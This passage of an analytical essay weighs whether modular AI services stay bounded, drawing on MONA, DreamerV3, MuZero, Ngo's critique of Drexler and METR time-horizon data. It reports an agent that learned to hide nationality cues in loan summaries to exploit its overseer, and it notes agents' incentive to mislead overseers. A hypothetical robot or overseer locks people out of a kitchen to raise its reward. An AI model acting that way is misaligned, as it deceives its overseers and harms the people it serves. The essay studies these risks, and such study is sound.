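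Farquhar and colleagues showed why this matters by deliberately breaking their own rule in the loan test. They let a frozen model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the summary. The agent again learned to slip nationality into its summaries, this time for the frozen model to pick up, even though its horizon was still a single step. They also proved that MONA leads to the best possible policy if the approval equals that policy's value function. A short horizon therefore doesn't limit an agent much by itself, and the limit comes from what the overseer can foresee and is willing to approve.

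MONA does nothing about undesirable actions that are rewarded within a single step, and the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer. MONA also doesn't guarantee short-sighted behaviour. Language models are trained to predict one token at a time and still write coherent paragraphs, and an agent trained with MONA could similarly carry out a long plan that its training didn't directly encourage. Farquhar and colleagues expect the method to reduce performance to some extent, since an overseer wouldn't approve of a brilliant move that nobody understands, and they advised against using it for the systems of 2025.

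### Goals that arrive at run time

Another way to bound an agent is to leave the goal out of its training. Zhou and colleagues did this with ID-WM, which they trained on recordings without any rewards. The planner in *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) works similarly, with a single level of planning. A person provides an image of the desired result, and the planner tests sequences of actions in its world model. It prefers the sequence whose predicted states are closest to that image on average. For the household robot, the image might show a cup on the table. Once the cup is there, the robot has nothing left to gain, and its planner doesn't consider cups it might have to move on later days.

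An agent doesn't have to search to be bounded. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) keeps a trained world model unchanged and adds a controller that chooses an action directly from the current situation and the goal. That controller is a kind of policy, but it still depends on someone else for its goal. Having a policy network therefore doesn't settle whether an agent is bounded.

These planners come close to Drexler's definition, though some of their bounds are just test conditions. *Sensorimotor World Models* (2026) gives its planner 50 steps to reach a goal 25 steps away. ID-WM's planning procedure has no built-in step limit. It plans, acts and replans until it reaches the goal, so with an impossible goal it would continue until it was stopped. The objective also leaves out side effects that aren't visible in the goal image, such as a vase breaking outside the frame.

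Whatever supplies the goals can also remove the bounds. If a simple program replaced the person and showed the robot a new goal image every time it finished, the robot would deliver cups all day. Each delivery would still be a bounded task, and the robot would still have no reason to lock the kitchen door for the sake of later ones. But if the program chose images to maximise the number of cups delivered in a year, it might well show the robot an image of a locked door, which would make locking the door the robot's next task.

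### Structure, objective and setting

In each of these comparisons, one version of the agent was bounded and another was not, though both had the same networks. Most of the bounds come from the objective or the setting. The objective includes the discount factor, the end of the episode and the reward for side effects. The setting includes the available actions, the limit on computation, the decision to stop learning and the source of the goal. Changing these does not require changing the division into world model, critic and actor.

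The structure still affects how easily engineers can set the bounds. They can freeze DreamerV3's actor and deliver it without the parts that train it. They can give ID-WM a new goal for each task because its world model was never tied to a reward. But separate parts don't necessarily bring an agent closer to Drexler's race car, which has lost every ability its task doesn't need. DreamerV3's world model has to reconstruct the whole camera image, so it learns about the sofa and the kitchen door as well as the cup. MuZero is less modular, but it is closer to a bounded service in this respect because its hidden state needs to hold only what helps to predict rewards, values and actions.

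## The argument against safety through modularity, premise by premise

DreamerV3 and MuZero consist of specialised parts, yet each assembled agent works towards a single score. This suggests an argument against Drexler's view of advanced AI. If specialised parts can add up to an agent with one long-term objective, then building AI from specialised services shouldn't reassure anyone. Step by step, the argument is:

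1. Agents such as DreamerV3 and MuZero are modular.
2. As wholes, they pursue one objective over long horizons.
3. A system that does this is not a bounded service.
4. So modular structure does not guarantee that a system is bounded.
5. AI services would relate to one another as the modules of these agents do.
6. So a system of AI services offers no assurance of being bounded.

### Whether the modules are services

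Step 1 is truer of DreamerV3 and the 2018 World Models agent than of MuZero. DreamerV3 has a separate loss for each of its three networks, while MuZero uses one joint loss for all of its networks.

Drexler could object that DreamerV3's networks are the wrong kind of parts. In a chapter on end-to-end training, he grants that a network trained on reward may contain distinct parts, such as one for images and one for memory, but he says that they don't correspond to tasks in the application. A customer might ask for a translation or a driving route, but not for a λ-return, so on this view DreamerV3 is still a black box despite its separate networks.

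Yet Drexler's examples of predictive services include a model that predicts the outcome of an action in a given state, and another that predicts whether people would approve of an outcome. DreamerV3's world model and reward predictor do almost the same jobs. Drexler also imagines a car that drives to a destination its user has picked and uses predicted human approval to help it steer. If the car used predicted reward instead, it would work much like a planner with a learned world model.

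Drexler describes these services as fixed functions, whereas DreamerV3's world model keeps changing as the actor collects new data. Dreamer 4 is closer to his description because its transformer stays frozen while the policy trains in imagination.

### Modularity and long horizons in the same agent

Step 2 is weakened because the best evidence for modularity and the best evidence for long horizons come from different agents, neither of which has both properties. MuZero gives the result of a Go game full weight from the first move, but its parts train together. DreamerV3's parts mostly train separately, but its effective horizon in Minecraft was 17 seconds, and it earned a reward at each milestone on the way to the diamond.

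ID-WM comes closer because it has two world models, finds its own subgoals and can spend up to 2,000 steps on an attempt, although a person gives it the goal. A designer could also raise DreamerV3's discount factor, or reward the agent only at the end of a long task. The agent might then fail to learn, but not because it is divided into networks.

"Pursue one objective" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the training or the trained actor. DreamerV3's loss pushes the actor towards high return during training. It is much less certain that the trained actor has a stable goal, since the CoinRun agent learned to run to the end of the level and ignore the coin. The argument only requires the claim about training. If locking people out of the kitchen raises the return, training favours a policy that locks the door, whatever goal an observer ascribes to that policy.

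### Long tasks that end

Step 3 is false. MuZero pursues a distant result when it plays a single game of chess, but it is still a bounded service. An objective conflicts with bounded service when it has no end, or when more time and resources would always help achieve it. The household robot that earns a reward for every cup it ever delivers has such an objective.

Step 3 would be true if it were limited to such objectives. But DreamerV3 in Minecraft and MuZero in chess don't have such objectives, so the first three steps would no longer support step 4.

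The kitchen door example supports step 4 better. Two robots with the same networks and losses can differ in whether they have a reason to lock the door, so the structure can't guarantee that a system is bounded. The argument doesn't require any existing agent to have a dangerous objective. The two robots are hypothetical, but Farquhar and colleagues found a similar difference in trained agents when they changed only the horizon.

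The lack of a guarantee is a modest conclusion, because a safety measure can reduce risk without guaranteeing safety. Drexler would probably accept step 4 anyway. He argues that a system of services need not maximise any utility function, which leaves open that it might. He writes that people could combine services to produce complex agent behaviours, "up to and including those of unitary AGI [artificial general intelligence] systems", and that such behaviour could also emerge unintentionally. The dispute is over how likely that behaviour is.

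### How services differ from modules

If modular structure does not guarantee safety, it does not guarantee the safety of a service system, and step 5 is not needed to show this. But services might be safer for another reason, such as having separate owners. Step 5 rules out that possibility by treating services as if they were Dreamer's modules.

Drexler's case against treating them this way starts with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that an agent whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. Drexler points out that this implies little about a single service, because an agent that acts only once can't choose inconsistently. It meets the conditions trivially, and its utility function may cover nothing beyond one translated sentence. The theorem also doesn't provide a utility function for a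 group of services. There is no standard way to add up the utilities of different agents, and agents that each choose rationally can produce a result that is worse for all of them.

Suppose two companies each run a delivery robot in the same kitchen. When a robot clears the counter, it loses 1 point and the other robot gains 3. If each company trains its robot only on that robot's own return, neither robot will clear the counter, because it would lose a point whatever the other robot does. Both score 0, although both would have scored 2 if both had cleared it. If one company trained both robots on their combined return, each would clear the counter, because doing so adds 2 points to the total.

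The robots could have identical networks in both cases. DreamerV3's networks are more like the pair of robots with the combined return. Their losses differ, but the actor is trained to raise a single return, using the other networks' outputs.

Drexler also sees value in services that work against each other, such as one that proposes actions and another that criticises them. He gives generative adversarial networks as an example of useful conflict. The generator and the classifier have opposed losses, but one developer chose both losses and gets better images from the conflict. MuZero plays against itself for a similar reason. Competing parts can therefore still serve a single purpose, and a critic is a real check only if its developer rewards it for finding flaws, regardless of whether the plan goes ahead.

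Drexler answers the worry that rival services could collude by arguing that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt to each other's purposes, and that collusion gets harder as the actors become more numerous and varied. This is a good answer, but the parts of a system can work together without colluding. In the 2018 World Models agent, V and M were already fixed when C learned to use them to raise the score in a car-racing game.

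A client of several services can also choose which of them to deal with, as Drexler notes, whereas DreamerV3's actor has only one critic. How much the comparison with modules holds depends on who owns the services:

| | DreamerV3's networks | Services run by one company | Services with separate owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Separate losses, with one return for the actor | The company's choice, possibly a shared score | Each owner's own |
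| Clients outside the system | None | Possibly | Usually |
| Choice of a rival service | No | Only if the company allows it | Yes, if a rival exists |
| Who can refuse a request | Nobody | The company | Each owner |

Step 5 is therefore a poor description of services with separate owners, but it could be accurate for services run by one company. A separate lock company could refuse to lock residents out of their own kitchen, no matter who asked, while a company that also runs the deliveries has less reason to refuse.

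### Ngo's case for unified systems

Separately owned services would offer little protection if developers had strong reasons to merge them. The AI researcher Richard Ngo thought developers would have such reasons, as he explained in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (Ngo, 2019) after several conversations with Drexler. He agreed that AI services would probably replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before a single system could do nearly everything. His main objection was that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

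Ngo began from the premise that the only general intelligences we know of, humans, are individuals with open-ended goals. People became intelligent by interacting with the world in a fairly unconstrained way, and many researchers hope to produce AGI similarly, by training reinforcement learning agents in simulated worlds. Ngo argued that such agents wouldn't be bounded even if someone used them as services. He also expected researchers to favour single agents because people habitually think in terms of individuals with goals. Drexler answers that human-like skills don't imply human-like goals. Training on episodes that end would support him, provided that nothing after the end counts.

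Ngo also objects that many complex tasks don't split neatly into subtasks. While writing his comments, he had to keep in mind an overall impression of Drexler's ideas. This impression drew on a lot of background knowledge and changed as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would hold such an impression and share it with a separate service that wrote essays.

Ngo accepted that AGI might be modular, but argued that developers who insist on specifying, or even understanding, what each module does and how the modules connect would lose to developers who leave both to training. He wrote that end-to-end training was already beating other methods on simpler tasks, and that learned representations were beating hand-designed ones. But if any part that does useful computation counts as a service, the word loses its meaning. Each lobe of the human brain would then be a service, and the brain as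 a whole would still be unsafe in all the usual ways.

DreamerV3 lies between the two kinds of system in Ngo's argument. Its designers chose which network would predict, which would evaluate and which would act, but training determined the meaning of the codes that pass between them. The networks in a system can therefore have known roles even when the interface between them is learned. MuZero's success fits Ngo's view, but without a comparison with separate training, it is weak evidence that separately trained parts would have performed worse.

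Drexler also accepts that end-to-end reinforcement learning is powerful, and expects developers to use it to train focused components. At the time, transferring skills even between similar games was difficult, so he saw little reason to train one undifferentiated system on conversation, driving and AI research together. He argues that a separate component can learn about things that are rare in any one application. Children seldom chase balls into the road, so a system that learns only from driving may predict this badly, but a separate model of human behaviour could learn it from playgrounds. Such components could be distinct and still closely integrated, so the interfaces between them could be learned.

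Language models have since weakened part of this case. Four years after his report, Drexler acknowledged that he had imagined specialised systems, whereas a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. He accepted that this significantly weakened his argument that a single general system would be too complex, though it didn't settle the question. He also accepted that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He still considered the services model a good description of AI. Developers give a general model a focused role through further training and prompts, and often combine it with other models and tools. He knew of no persuasive argument that a powerful single agent would be more valuable or safer than an equally capable system of task-focused agents.

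This development also partly confirms a prediction of Ngo's. He thought that if many services needed the same faculties, unifying them would be more efficient, especially if the unified system could pick up new tasks quickly without retraining. Language models have brought many faculties together in one network, but developers still assign it separate tasks. Services built on the same network may be less varied than Drexler's answer about collusion requires. Drexler replied that training and prompting can make copies differ, and that developers can choose whether to give them persistent memory or let them communicate.

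### What would turn services into one agent

Ngo expected that someone would have to build an overseer, a service that combines the other services to perform new tasks. An overseer would need a broad understanding of the world, and probably very long episodes to carry out and monitor its plans. If it was goal-directed, it could use the other services for its own goals, even if each service was bounded.

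Suppose a company has one service that delivers a cup, another that locks a door on request, and a third that predicts how long deliveries will take. None of them has a reason to lock people out of the kitchen. The company then trains an overseer to direct them and rewards it for each cup delivered during the month. With the figures from the earlier example, locking the door breaks even after 12 deliveries, so the overseer has a reason to lock it, even though the services still only carry out single requests. The overseer would not have this reason if the company rewarded it for one delivery at a time and counted nothing afterwards.

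Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer out of bounded services. One service might propose a plan, another might predict its effects, and a third might estimate whether people would approve. Ngo concluded that the real disagreement was about how well such an overseer would compete with a unified one. The experiments with Dreamer and MuZero don't answer this question, because their designers never built the alternative.

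Yann LeCun's 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes an architecture that places something like an overseer inside a single agent. The architecture has modules for perception, prediction, action, short-term memory and cost, and a configurator that adjusts them to the task. A fixed part of the cost module measures how undesirable the agent's present state is, and a trainable critic predicts future costs. The actor looks for actions with a low predicted cost.

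LeCun's design has more kinds of modules than DreamerV3, but they all help minimize a single cost function. The scope of the agent's objective would depend on what its designers put into that function and how far into the future the agent added up the cost. The planners that work from a goal image use part of this design, with the distance to the image as the cost.

A company could also unify its services without an overseer, by retraining all of them on the number of cups delivered each month. The lock service might then learn to lock the door without a request, because doing so would raise its own score. Step 5 would then be true, because the services would have separate roles but a common return, much like jointly trained modules.

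Competition could push companies in this direction. Ngo expected them to save time and money by removing people from decisions. A company has little reason to keep a chief executive who can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it. The narrow systems could then merge into one that makes decisions, acts on them and has an unbounded goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

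Services could also cause trouble without becoming an agent. Drexler expects a system of services to develop "tropisms", by analogy with plants growing towards light. Developers keep services that work and don't break down, services acquire resources by selling something useful, and competition improves the technology. The system therefore tends to preserve itself and gain resources, as an economy does, without any part planning to. Drexler thinks it would be a mistake to infer that the system has a will. But this process could still cut people off from something they need, so showing that a set of services isn't an agent doesn't show that it's safe.

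Step 6 is correct if it means that dividing a system into services doesn't guarantee safety, but it goes too far if it means that services would be no safer than a single agent. Ngo himself thought that a superintelligent system of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent pursuing an unbounded goal.

He nevertheless recommended, with less confidence than in his other claims, that technical researchers focus on unified agents. He expected such agents to overtake services eventually because they would be more efficient and would work harder on improving themselves. He doubted that countries could coordinate to prevent this. He also argued that more likely risks are easier to reduce in absolute terms. Cutting a 50% risk by a tenth removes 5 percentage points, while cutting a 5% risk by nine tenths removes only 4.5.

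### Whether modularity makes agents coherent

Separate modules are not enough to make an agent pursue goals coherently, since V and M in the 2018 agent had no preference for any outcome. This counts against a stronger claim that sometimes accompanies the argument, that dividing an agent into a world model, critic and actor is what makes it coherent. If that were true, modularity would itself be a source of danger. Studying agents without such modules can show whether the modules are necessary.

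*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that plays Sokoban without an explicit world model. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. The agent is a recurrent network called DRC, which does three rounds of computation before each move. The researchers trained it for 250 million steps.

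They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the agent's plans from its internal state. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Another made the same kind of prediction about the agent's own movements. The probes did far better with the network's internal state than with the board alone, so the network had already computed something about its future moves. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, its plans improved during the extra rounds of computation.

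A network could contain such information without using it, so Bush and colleagues changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, and altered the network's state to represent the long route as the plan. When they changed the plan for the agent's own path, the agent took the long route and still solved the level in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28% to 34% of cases. Redirecting a box worked in 56% to 81% of cases, compared with 4% to 32% for random changes.

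This is strong evidence that the agent planned, and that planning doesn't require a separate world model. Bush and colleagues cite earlier work in which DRC agents outperformed MuZero in Sokoban. But the network's layout matched Sokoban's grid, which may have made it easier to learn to plan there. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pacman game, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

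Explicit structure can still help. Adding a second world model raised ID-WM's success on distant goals from zero to half. Overall, the evidence counts against the claim that coherence depends on modularity, but some divisions can help an agent plan further ahead.

Language-model agents provide a test on much longer tasks. Typically, one network reads the task, reasons in text and chooses each command, while an ordinary program runs the commands. The nonprofit METR measures such agents by their time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% time horizon as the task length, measured by how long human experts take, at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time.

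Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that these horizons have grown from about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5 to 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. The 12-hour figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would take to do them. By one estimate from METR (2026), correcting errors in the task lengths could lower the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

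Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that time horizons on real research tasks are far shorter than METR's chart suggests, citing data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. But even a few hours of expert work usually involves many steps that depend on each other, so an agent doesn't need separately trained world, value and policy networks to complete long tasks.

A 12-hour horizon measures a task by how long it would take a person. It isn't evidence that an agent plans 12 hours ahead, or that it would pursue anything once the task was over. Lee describes the tasks in METR's chart as well-defined, self-contained and easy to verify, so a system that completed one and stopped would fit Drexler's idea of a service quite well. The tasks also don't involve other autonomous agents, a limitation that METR acknowledges and Witkin emphasises in *Against the METR graph*. The horizons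 therefore provide little evidence about how a set of services would behave together.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a November 2026 METR update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that required judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

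An overseer would need this kind of judgement to decide which services to combine and what to use them for. AI may therefore become good at long, well-defined tasks some time before it becomes good at directing a whole system of services, although the gap could close quickly.
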